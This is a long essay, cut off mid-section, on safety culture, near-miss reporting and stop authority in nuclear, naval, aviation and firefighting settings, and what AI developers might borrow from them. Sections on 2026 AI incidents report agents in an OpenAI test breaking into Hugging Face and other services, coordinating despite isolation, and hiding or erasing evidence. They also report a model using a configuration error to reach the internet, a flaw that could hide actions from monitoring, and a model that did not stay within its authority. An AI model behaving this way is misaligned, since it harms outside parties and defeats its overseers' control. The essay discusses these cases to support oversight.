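# Safety culture and public consent in high-hazard industries, and what they offer AI development

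## Safety culture, public trust and public consensus: what the words mean

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety when safety competes with other goals, such as output, cost or a launch date. The term comes from nuclear power and has since spread to most high-hazard industries, meaning those in which one failure can kill many people or harm people far outside the company. These include aviation, chemicals, offshore oil and parts of biotechnology. Each of these industries had to learn to run a dangerous technology without frequent disaster, and to persuade the people who live beside it, travel in it or work with it to tolerate the remaining danger. People discussing that persuasion often use words like "trust", "consensus" and "consent" as if they were interchangeable.

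### Where "safety culture" comes from

At 01:23 on 26 April 1986, reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during an electrical test. The staff were checking whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power essential equipment briefly, until the diesel generators took over. Four months later, Soviet scientists explained the accident to more than 500 experts in Vienna, at a meeting arranged with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), the agency's panel of outside advisers, then had about a week to write up what it had heard.

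The phrase "safety culture" entered the literature through the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), in which INSAG located the root cause of the accident in the "human element". INSAG asked for better training, internal and external audits of the utility to prevent complacency, and constant awareness among staff of the possible consequences of departing from procedure. It considered written procedures insufficient without a "nuclear safety culture" to reinforce them, and wanted that culture to work alongside disciplinary measures.

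The meaning of "safety culture" was unclear at first. A second INSAG report, in 1988, referred to personal dedication and "an all pervading safety thinking", which did not help managers judge whether their plants had a safety culture. The panel tried to settle the meaning in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually cited by its series number, INSAG-4. It acknowledged in the opening pages that there was no consensus, then offered a one-sentence definition.

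INSAG's definition of safety culture begins by calling it an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes". The characteristics are structural and include reporting lines, budgets, training and an internal unit that checks on everyone else. Attitudes are what people bring to the work, such as a readiness to question. INSAG wanted both because it thought good practices were insufficient if people followed them mechanically. It applied the phrase "in organizations and individuals" broadly, to designers, manufacturers, researchers, regulators and even the legislature, as well as the control room crew.

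The next words, "which establishes that", define the culture by its result. By this definition, a plant with fine slogans and frequent surveys has no safety culture, rather than a weak one, if its safety problems go unattended. Many later writers, and sometimes INSAG itself, use the term neutrally for something every organisation has in a better or worse state. A good deal of argument about whether culture "works" comes from people switching between these two senses.

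"As an overriding priority" means that safety comes first when it conflicts with production targets or project schedules. The definition gives this priority to "nuclear plant safety issues", so it concerns the plant and what could escape from it. Engineers in other industries call this process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and releases, and distinguish it from the prevention of slips, falls and other personal injuries. A site can have very few personal injuries and still be close to an explosion.

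Finally, these issues must "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Attention has to be proportionate because nobody can give every issue the maximum. But this wording does not specify who judges significance, or on the basis of what knowledge.

INSAG also expected everyone to insist, "But this is what we do already". It therefore added an appendix of questions for organisations to ask themselves, because it reasoned that attitudes are intangible but leave tangible signs. The agency has since widened the definition of safety culture, and the version on the website *Nuclear Safety Culture* adds behaviours and institutions to the original list.

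### Two accounts of one accident

In November 1992 INSAG revised its findings on Chernobyl after two Soviet expert commissions had re-examined the accident. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, withdrew several of the charges against the operators. In 1986 the panel had written that normal procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts of thermal power, but no such rule existed. It had treated the disconnection of the emergency cooling system as a violation, but the chief engineer had approved it for the test. It had also thought that one of the automatic shutdowns the operators blocked would have saved the reactor. Normal procedures required them to block it at low power, and leaving it active might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

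The emphasis shifted to the reactor's design. In the state the plant had reached that night, any extra steam in the cooling water sped up the chain reaction, which produced more heat and so more steam. The control rods made this worse. Each absorbing rod had a length of graphite hanging below it, and when a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin with a surge of power. INSAG now thought this surge "probably a decisive contributory factor". Staff at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, had found the effect in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes but made none, apparently because of a widespread view that the conditions in which it mattered would never arise. The Chernobyl crew also could not easily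 check their safety margin, because the instruments that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time.

INSAG's 1992 report shifted some of the blame from the operators to the designers, but it was not the complete reversal that people often describe. INSAG did not retract its 1986 report, which had itself mentioned features of the reactor, and it still called critical actions of the operators "most ill judged". The operators had changed the test on the spot and gone ahead at 200 megawatts when they could not reach the planned power level, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. The 1992 report also widened the charge of poor safety culture to cover the Soviet design offices and regulators as well as the plant.

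This history is a reason to be cautious about explaining accidents by culture, partly because of the evidence such explanations rest on. In 1986 INSAG relied on the Soviet delegation's account, which it found plausible, and did not try to construct another. The Western industry also had little reason to press, since blaming the attitudes of a dead or disgraced night shift did little harm to anyone else. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that the industry's spokesmen were busy assuring an anxious public that such an accident could not happen at home, and that they endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

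The other part is logical. In 1986 the disconnection of the emergency cooling system counted as a broken rule. In 1992 INSAG found that the rules allowed the disconnection and that it had made no difference to the accident, but still cited it as a sign of poor safety culture because the system had stayed off for so long. If the verdict stands whatever the facts are, it explains little about the cause. Poor safety culture does seem the right description of the neglected warning from Ignalina, because the 1991 definition covers exactly this case, a safety issue that did not receive the attention its significance warranted. But nobody could say so until somebody had found the defective rods. The word "culture" is more useful after an investigator has identified the fault and the people who knew of it than as a substitute for that work.

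### Culture and climate, trust and trustworthiness, consensus and consent

Safety climate is what employees say about safety at work when surveyed at a particular time. Researchers can measure it, so they usually use it as a proxy for safety culture. Suppose nine in ten workers at a refinery agree on a questionnaire that safety comes first, but supervisors put off repairing a leaking valve whenever orders run late. The questionnaire measures the climate but misses the supervisors' habit, which is part of the culture. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, whom *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes, advised investigators to look for such gaps between what an organisation professes and what it does, and then to ask what drives the behaviour.

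Trust is an attitude that the public holds towards a company or regulator, while trustworthiness is the organisation's actual competence, honesty and reliability. Passengers may trust an airline that falsifies its maintenance records and avoid a careful one because of a crash twenty years ago. An advertising campaign can raise trust in a company without making it more trustworthy, so a rise in trust is not by itself good news.

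Consensus means that people agree. Consent to a public hazard means that those affected accepted it through a procedure in which they could have refused. Acquiescence means only that they do not resist. A town near a proposed nuclear waste store could show any of the three. If a poll finds nearly everyone in favour, there is consensus, even if nobody gave the town a say. If the council holds a veto and votes to accept, the town has consented, even if the margin was narrow and some residents objected loudly. If the residents dislike the plan but cannot stop it and have grown tired of meetings, they have acquiesced, and the developer may mistake this for agreement.

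### The accidents behind the institutions

Much of the system for handling these hazards was developed within a single decade, after five accidents. Two happened at nuclear power stations, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Chernobyl. Gas from a pesticide plant poisoned the Indian city of Bhopal, the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea.

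| Accident | Date | Deaths | Institution that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 28 March 1979 | None directly | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body through which American utilities inspect one another (1979) |
| Bhopal | 2–3 December 1984 | Thousands; the total is in dispute | Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code (Canada 1985, United States 1988) |
| Challenger | 28 January 1986 | 7 | A NASA safety office reporting directly to the head of the agency (1986) |
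| Chernobyl | 26 April 1986 | 31 by September 1986; later cancers in dispute | World Association of Nuclear Operators, which extended peer inspection worldwide (1989) |
| Piper Alpha | 6 July 1988 | 167 | British regulations requiring a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an installation is safe enough (1992) |

The 31 deaths listed for Chernobyl include only the plant workers and firefighters whom the IAEA panel counted within five months. The same panel expected radiation to raise cancer mortality among 75 million people in the European Soviet Union by between 0.03 and 0.15 per cent. If one person in five normally dies of cancer, the rate the panel assumed for the evacuees, that comes to between 4,500 and 22,500 further deaths, none of which a doctor could trace to the reactor. The scale of the response to these accidents did not match the number of deaths. Three Mile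 Island killed nobody directly, but it led American utilities to set up their own inspectorate within the year.

### Why the question has reached AI

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to have accidents that affect outsiders. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform is widely used in the field. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reported that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and took four private code repositories. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*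 (2026) reported independent findings that some 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another despite OpenAI's attempts to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) also gave the figure of about 700, and reported the finding that agents tried to hide or erase evidence of what they had done. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, told Hugging Face the next day and gave its public account on 21 July. It said that none of its own customer data was involved, and called the episode a "warning shot". The episode was small compared with the accidents in the table, since code was stolen but no injuries were reported. But one company's decision about how to run a test affected another company that had no part in it.

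There are roughly six views of what the older industries can teach such companies. Some people would build safety inside the organisation by giving those responsible for it enough rank and money to win arguments with production managers. Advocates of blame-free reporting think the best protection is early news of small errors and near misses, which employees will report only if they won't lose their jobs for it. Others would have companies inspect one another, since an industry's own engineers know where to look and an accident at the worst company harms all the rest. Believers in outside authority expect all of these measures to fail under commercial pressure unless a regulator can refuse permission or halt operations. Those who put the public first argue that experts and officials, however competent, have no right to decide without the people who will bear the risk. Sceptics, following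 the sociologist Charles Perrow, hold that some systems are so complex and fast-moving that catastrophic accidents will happen whatever the culture, so the only question is whether to build them.

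## The case for building safety inside the organisation

In the mid-1980s three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began studying organisations that had avoided the disasters their work seemed likely to cause. Perrow had recently published his pessimistic view of such organisations, but the Berkeley group picked three that seemed to be coping: the electricity grid of Pacific Gas & Electric in California, air traffic control, and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They later added Pacific Gas & Electric's nuclear power station at Diablo Canyon. They called these high-reliability organisations, meaning ones that run a dangerous, complex operation with far fewer serious failures than its hazards would suggest. Roberts proposed a rough test, under which an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of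 thousands of times and did not.

People who think safety has to come from inside the organisation draw heavily on what the group saw, especially at sea.

### Authority on a flight deck

An aircraft carrier is an unlikely place to find reliability, because its crew launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck and almost the entire crew changes every forty months or so. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, keep aircraft miles apart and tend to stay in the job for years. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described what they had observed aboard two carriers, under four captains. Flight operations were much more collegial than they had expected; they had thought officers would run the ship by the book, with constant orders and salutes. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority to suspend flying at once, and a duty to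 do so if he saw danger. His superiors might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they would not penalise him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly when he was right.

*Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, by La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini, describes three ways in which the same people worked. In routine periods, orders still came down the hierarchy. When the tempo rose, rank gave way to skill, and a petty officer could direct a commander during a busy recovery of aircraft. In an emergency, everyone switched to a rehearsed response. Sailors knew which arrangement applied, so instructions from a junior specialist to a senior officer at busy times weren't insubordination.

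The crew also checked one another constantly. A landing jet catches a cable on the deck, and separate teams set four engines below deck to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull the hook out of the jet, and if it is too light, the jet can roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened to the settings over the radio net for anything that did not fit the routine. By April 1987 the crews of USS Enterprise had made about a million of these settings over 250,000 landings without losing an aircraft to a recorded setting error. Experienced crew members estimated that there had been six or seven serious errors of this kind across the whole fleet in twenty years.

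These observations are better evidence of how a successful crew works than of why it succeeds. The group chose organisations because they had good records, and did not check whether less successful ones had the same habits. It also studied only parts of the organisations it chose, and *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that flight operations were not necessarily representative of the whole ship, let alone the Navy.

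One incident in the 1987 article also suggests how far habits depend on time and money. The Navy cut a carrier's preparation period by "only" two weeks to save money, which forced the crew to finish training during a difficult exercise. The crew managed it, but Rochlin and colleagues thought the risks were visibly higher. They described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit until very late that it was not ready. An organisation with this culture can handle danger well but still take on dangerous tasks it should refuse.

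### Five principles, and a fire that broke them

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, of the University of Michigan, turned this research into advice for managers. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) they set out five principles and applied them to a failure, the Cerro Grande fire in New Mexico. In May 2000 a crew started a planned burn of 300 acres of undergrowth to prevent a larger fire. It escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and caused about $1 billion of damage.

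Preoccupation with failure means treating a small lapse as a symptom of something wrong with the system. Staff report errors and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and managers investigate them even when nobody was hurt. Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the two weeks before Cerro Grande. On the night itself, the crew could not put out the inner edge of their first strip of burning grass, but nobody treated either sign as a reason to stop.

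Reluctance to simplify means distrusting the label or score that makes a situation look familiar. The man in charge of the burn had rated its difficulty on a scale posted online by mistake. The correct scale would have put the burn above the level he was qualified to handle. He had also made the ratings weeks earlier, and policy did not require him to repeat them on the day. It helps to redo the assessment just before starting, preferably with someone who has not seen the first result.

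Sensitivity to operations means that managers know what is happening where the work is done, and adjust before small problems combine. The radio loop on an aircraft carrier serves this purpose. At Cerro Grande, the burn boss asked for a fresh crew to keep the fire under control, but the dispatch office replied that it could release one only after he declared the fire out of control.

Commitment to resilience means assuming that some errors will get through and keeping people and skills in reserve to contain them. The remaining firefighters had been on duty for close to thirty hours when relief came, well past their normal limit of sixteen. In a shorter article, also called *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe recommend rotating staff through different positions so that more people can take over when something fails.

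Deference to expertise means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. In a fire that Weick and Sutcliffe describe, a temporary dispatcher would not approve a request for more firefighters at three in the morning until his supervisor arrived at seven, although the burn boss on the mountain knew far more about the fire than either of them. But deference can also be dangerous. When Paul Gleason, a celebrated firefighter, later took charge, Weick and Sutcliffe suspect that others may have watched less carefully because they assumed he would notice anything important.

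The five principles are sensible, but breaches of them are easy to find after a disaster. The official inquiry did not think the crew's judgements were unreasonable given what they knew beforehand. As with the verdicts on Chernobyl, the label can be accurate without explaining much. A programme that adopted specific practices and then counted its losses is a better test.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A brazed pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, where spray shorted the electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air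 pipes had frozen and blocked the flow.

The shipyard already had a warning. During the submarine's last maintenance period, workers tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were below standard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The reactor was held to stricter standards. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, the president of the court of inquiry told a congressional committee that workers saw design criteria outside the nuclear plant as goals, not requirements.

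The Navy set up its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, within two months. Its narrow purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other offices deal with fires, weapons and reactors. For every part that matters to that purpose, the Navy requires a record of the work, such as a weld form or test result, signed by the person who did it. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the part, however good the work was. Auditors check a sample of the work and the records before the submarine goes to sea, and officials review the evidence again after sea trials before they allow unrestricted operations.

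Sullivan described three separate offices behind each certificate. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. The technical authority sets the engineering requirements, and only its specialists can approve an exception. A safety and quality office runs the audits. The programme manager must present the evidence with the other two present and in agreement, and any of the three can stop the process until they have resolved a problem. A manager who is behind schedule therefore cannot relax the standard himself, as the shipyard in effect did with Thresher's joints.

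Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about thirteen more in the forty years before Sullivan's testimony. It lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968, with 99 men. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented. SUBSAFE does not account for the whole difference, because the earlier period includes the primitive boats of the First World War. Sullivan was also defending a programme whose technical requirements he supervised. Still, no certified submarine had sunk in forty years of deep diving.

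In the mid-1980s, audits and a series of component failures worried the Navy enough to order a full review. The reviewers found complacency after years of success, and people were again beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The court of inquiry had identified the same fault in 1963, and the Navy had built its whole programme around avoiding it. Today staff attend annual training at which they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The Navy evidently does not expect the culture to last without such reminders and auditors.

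Certified pipes also do not prevent accidents that happen because a crew will not challenge its captain. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing boat and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, attributed the collision partly to a sonar operator and a technician who did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it.

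### Teaching crews to speak up

Airlines had faced the same problem more than twenty years earlier. On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided in fog on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people, after a KLM captain began his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, said that it was, and nobody questioned him further. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, and ten people died. The captain had been occupied with a landing-gear fault, and his colleagues mentioned the fuel but did not get him to act on it. American accident investigators recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews, and teach crews to be assertive.

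In the resulting training, called crew resource management, captains learn to brief the crew before departure and to ask for challenges. When something breaks, one pilot flies the aircraft while another works on the fault, so somebody is always watching the fuel. Junior officers learn a script for raising a concern: address the captain by name or title, say what is wrong, propose an action, and ask for agreement. Some airlines also teach that a pilot who gets no adequate response to two challenges should take control.

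The script matters because the quiet crew member often sees the danger. At Portland the crew had the relevant figure in front of them but no normal way to contradict the captain. Both sides could ignore a hint more easily than a sentence that ended in a question.

### Who may stop a training run

For a frontier developer, the equivalent of a sailor halting flights would be an engineer halting a training run or a launch. The comparison is useful partly because the consequences differ so much. A mistaken halt on deck may last only minutes, and someone can soon check whether there was a loose bolt. Halting a large training run leaves expensive computers idle and may delay a product, while colleagues with nothing to do worry about their jobs or consider joining a competitor. The engineer may also never be able to show that the danger was real. A promise not to punish people who turn out to be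 wrong would therefore not cover the usual case, in which nobody finds out whether they were right. The company would have to protect the engineer's pay and promotion after a halt made in good faith, and decide in advance what everyone else does during the halt.

A company could also copy SUBSAFE's three offices. The head of the project would be responsible for the schedule, a separate technical authority would control the safety requirements, and an audit office would check the evidence. Any of the three could stop the model from going ahead. Like the Navy, the company could also review in two stages, requiring one approval before a model gets tools and network access inside the company and another before customers can use it. The first approval would matter at least as much as the second, since the attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

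### The halts of 2026

Several halts in 2026 give some idea of how developers behave when stopping is expensive. By then, they had few firm commitments to keep. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company had withdrawn that commitment in February.

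OpenAI slowed the development of its Astra model in early August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its written safety policy. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. This meant that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The August decision is encouraging because a test result changed the company's plans within days, before Astra had harmed anyone. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but the attack had happened only weeks earlier, so caution was not unpopular at the time.

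The training pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August was more plainly a response to an accident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's models had broken into four services besides Hugging Face. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and expand monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller ones continued. The Navy likewise restricted how deep its submarines could dive as soon as Thresher sank. Most organisations can be careful just after a disaster, so this pause is weak evidence of a safety culture.

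A month later another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which it fixed before restarting. This search for flaws was a practical example of preoccupation with failure, and it also showed that the August repairs had been incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.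 OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

Two other decisions come closer to stopping work before it causes harm. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authority. If the report is right, a bad test result was enough to stop a release, although the company was under heavy outside scrutiny by then. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A partial halt like this is less disruptive than stopping everything, which may make it easier for staff to request, but it depends on the company correctly judging which environments are risky.

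All of these were companies' announcements of their own decisions. They show that executives will sometimes accept a delay, but they are much weaker evidence of whether an engineer could have forced one. Better evidence would be a record of small halts, including mistaken ones, and of what happened to the people who called them.

### Does any of this suit research?

Some people who write about AI safety online, including some who want the companies to be more careful, doubt that much of this will transfer. Checklists work in aviation, they argue, because people understand aircraft well and repeat the same tasks, whereas researchers training a new model often don't know which step is dangerous. If managers impose procedures that do not fit, staff will complete them for show and learn that skipping them has no consequences. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the normalisation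 of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs because nothing bad has yet followed. In a second-hand anecdote from these discussions, trained scientists at a high-containment virus laboratory put off replacing filters and batteries in their protective suits after the warning had come on, because nothing had gone wrong so far.

Defenders of the high-reliability approach can reply that aircraft carriers never relied mainly on checklists. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy's written guidelines a "book of historical errors", useful for ruling out known mistakes but little help in running a deck well. When jets replaced propeller aircraft, crews had no manual for fitting them into existing routines and had to learn at sea. Another participant in the online discussions doubts that high-reliability organisations are the best model, and proposes chip design and self-driving cars instead.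 Engineers in those fields build something new each time, and a separate team, often larger than the design team, looks for faults. Their companies can release a product first in limited conditions, then more widely as evidence accumulates. One defender of the high-reliability approach suggests separating the rules that matter from those that exist only to protect someone from blame, so that procedures do not turn into ritual and staff do not learn to ignore every rule.

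There is a strong case for AI developers to borrow the authority to stop work and independent fault-finding from other industries. Neither practice requires anyone to know in advance which step is dangerous. The case for borrowing the practice of learning from repetition is weaker.

 

The crews of Enterprise had a quarter of a million landings to learn what normal sounded like, while an AI developer trains only a few models of its largest size, each different from the last. But some AI work does repeat, such as setting an agent's network permissions or checking that a test environment is sealed. OpenAI's September escape began with a configuration error, the kind of mistake checklists are designed to prevent.

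## The case for blame-free reporting of errors and near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, outside Washington, when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 85 passengers and seven crew. The crew had gone down to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for a later stretch of the approach, while still over high ground. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 727-231*, investigators blamed unclear air traffic control procedures and a misunderstanding between pilots and controllers about who was responsible for what.

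Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They discovered this only after landing (Jackman, 2016, *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years*). United had recently started a programme that let crews report safety problems anonymously, and these pilots used it. United warned its other pilots and notified the FAA, but there was no accepted way to get the warning to other airlines, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). *Secret is safe*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

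A near miss can therefore prevent an accident only if somebody admits to it and somebody else tells strangers who might make the same mistake. United's anonymous programme had secured the admission, but nobody had taken responsibility for passing the news on.

### Why people keep quiet

Many errors leave no trace except in the memory of the people who made them. Suppose a pilot climbs 500 feet too high, notices, and comes back down before anyone complains. She will probably be fine if she says nothing, whereas a report would give the regulator evidence for suspending her licence and would benefit only crews she will never meet. Her co-pilot has to go on working with her, so he is unlikely to report it either.

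Punishment does little to prevent slips because people make them unintentionally. But a pilot can choose whether to report a slip, so the threat of punishment affects reporting much more than flying. Blame-free reporting removes that threat, and the American aviation system also gives people a selfish reason to report.

### How the aviation system works

The FAA launched its reporting programme in spring 1975. On the original form, it promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days, but pilots had to send their reports to the agency that could ground them. The FAA soon concluded that pilots would report more freely to a third party. It chose NASA, which had aviation researchers but no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it, but NASA pays for the director to protect the system's independence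 (NASA, 2017).

Most reports come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others who work around aircraft, but anyone may file one. The reporter describes what happened and puts a name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts, who include retired controllers and mechanics as well as pilots, can use the strip to ask for more detail. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, so the reporter has proof of filing but NASA has no record of who filed. Analysts also remove identifying details from the report, so an airport may appear in the database as "ZZZ".

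The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two kinds of protection. First, the FAA will not ask NASA for a report and may not use one to punish anybody. Second, the FAA may learn of the same event from another source, such as a radar record, and find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she proves that she sent NASA a report within ten days. This waiver applies only if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate" and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. It also excludes crimes, accidents and events that reveal a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

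AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* acknowledges that some people file reports out of concern for safety and others to gain immunity. The motive hardly matters for learning, since a self-interested report of a confusing runway sign is as useful as a public-spirited one. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, asked whether immunity was the vital provision. The FAA seems to have thought immunity was not enough, because it had offered it from the start and still decided that it needed NASA.

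When a report suggests a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA. In its first three months the system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts, 108 of which drew a response, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By 2025 it was receiving an average of 11,000 reports a month (AIN, 2025). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports, compared with one for every eleven at the start.

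The falling ratio could mean that most reports now describe known hazards, or that alerts have not kept pace with the volume of reports. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* discusses a joint FAA and NASA evaluation, which found that the alert process needed improvement and that immunity and confidentiality limited what could be done. Once NASA has returned the strip, nobody can ask the pilot another question. NASA concedes that it cannot know how many accidents the system has prevented. The volume of reports shows that people trust the system enough to use it, which is some evidence that the incentives work but little evidence about whether the system prevents crashes.

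### Pooling the airlines' data

Aviation's best-known safety result comes from a different programme, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Two airliners crashed in the United States in May and July 1996, killing 340 people. A White House commission told the FAA to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent within ten years. Government and industry formed CAST in autumn 1997, with the same reduction as its target for 2007. Members analysed accidents for common causes and designed fixes, which airlines adopted voluntarily.

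CAST reported in 2007 that it had beaten the target, with a fall of 83 per cent. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives the same figure for the fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008, but credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. The percentage is also unsteady, because fatal accidents had become so rare that one crash more or less could change it considerably. In 2006, FlightGlobal reported that the three-year average was 0.23 fatal accidents per million departures, which was 65 per cent below the 1998 level.

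Most of the 83 per cent reduction came before the main pool of airline data existed. That pool, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), began only in 2007, according to its own timeline. NHTSA (2016), the American road safety agency, described CAST as moving from studying past accidents to using incident data. The reduction is therefore better evidence for the value of competitors and a regulator agreeing on fixes than for sharing near misses, although people often cite it as proof that such sharing saves lives. CAST's next target, a further 50 per cent reduction between 2010 and 2025, is a fairer test of the pool.

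The pool combines FAA records with the airlines' own confidential safety data. Its first study, finished in 2008, examined terrain warnings, the cockpit alarms that sound when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. An airline that has two such alarms on one approach may blame careless crews, but if eight other airlines have each had two in the same place, the approach itself is probably at fault. In 1974, this kind of comparison could have shown that TWA faced the same danger United had narrowly escaped.

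### Where blame still belongs

The psychologist James Reason argued for a just culture, in which staff can report honest errors without punishment but managers still punish recklessness. No airline could promise never to punish anyone, because passengers would not accept it and most pilots would not want to fly with a colleague who could do as they liked. One test Reason recommended is to imagine someone else with the same training in the same situation. If that person might well have done the same thing, punishing the individual will achieve little.

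Suppose a pilot means to set the autopilot to 11,000 feet but sets it to 10,000. Her colleagues have all made similar mistakes, and fining her would only teach them to keep quiet about theirs. The FAA waives the penalty if she reports the mistake on time and meets the other conditions.

A shortcut that everyone takes is a harder case. Suppose that mechanics are supposed to inspect an aircraft's tail from a raised platform, but the hangar's only platform is always in use. For years they have inspected from the ground with a torch, and their manager, who wants flights to leave on time, has not objected. By Reason's test, the fault lies mainly with whoever failed to buy a second platform. But the mechanics acted deliberately, so the FAA's waiver does not cover them. They can still report the shortcut to NASA in confidence, but if the FAA finds out some other way, NASA's receipt will not protect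 their licences. The waiver therefore protects staff least where their reports would be most useful, since they usually know about such shortcuts long before an accident.

A pilot who flies passengers while drunk is clearly to blame. Anyone with the same training should have refused to fly, and NASA would pass a report of the crime to the authorities with his name on it.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has written at length on just culture, doubts that there is an objective line between honest error and recklessness for a fair-minded manager to find. He thinks the important question is who draws it. If mechanics take their usual shortcut, miss a crack and the aircraft crashes, a prosecutor may well call the shortcut reckless, although everyone called it normal the day before. A company can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who will judge such cases and by including people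 who do the job. But company policy cannot bind a prosecutor, which is one reason legal protection matters too.

### Immunity for the powerful

An airline that has skipped safety work attracts less sympathy than a worried co-pilot. Under a separate FAA scheme, companies can avoid penalties by disclosing their own violations. Critics of such schemes fear that a company could break the rules for as long as doing so was profitable, then confess when discovery seemed likely.

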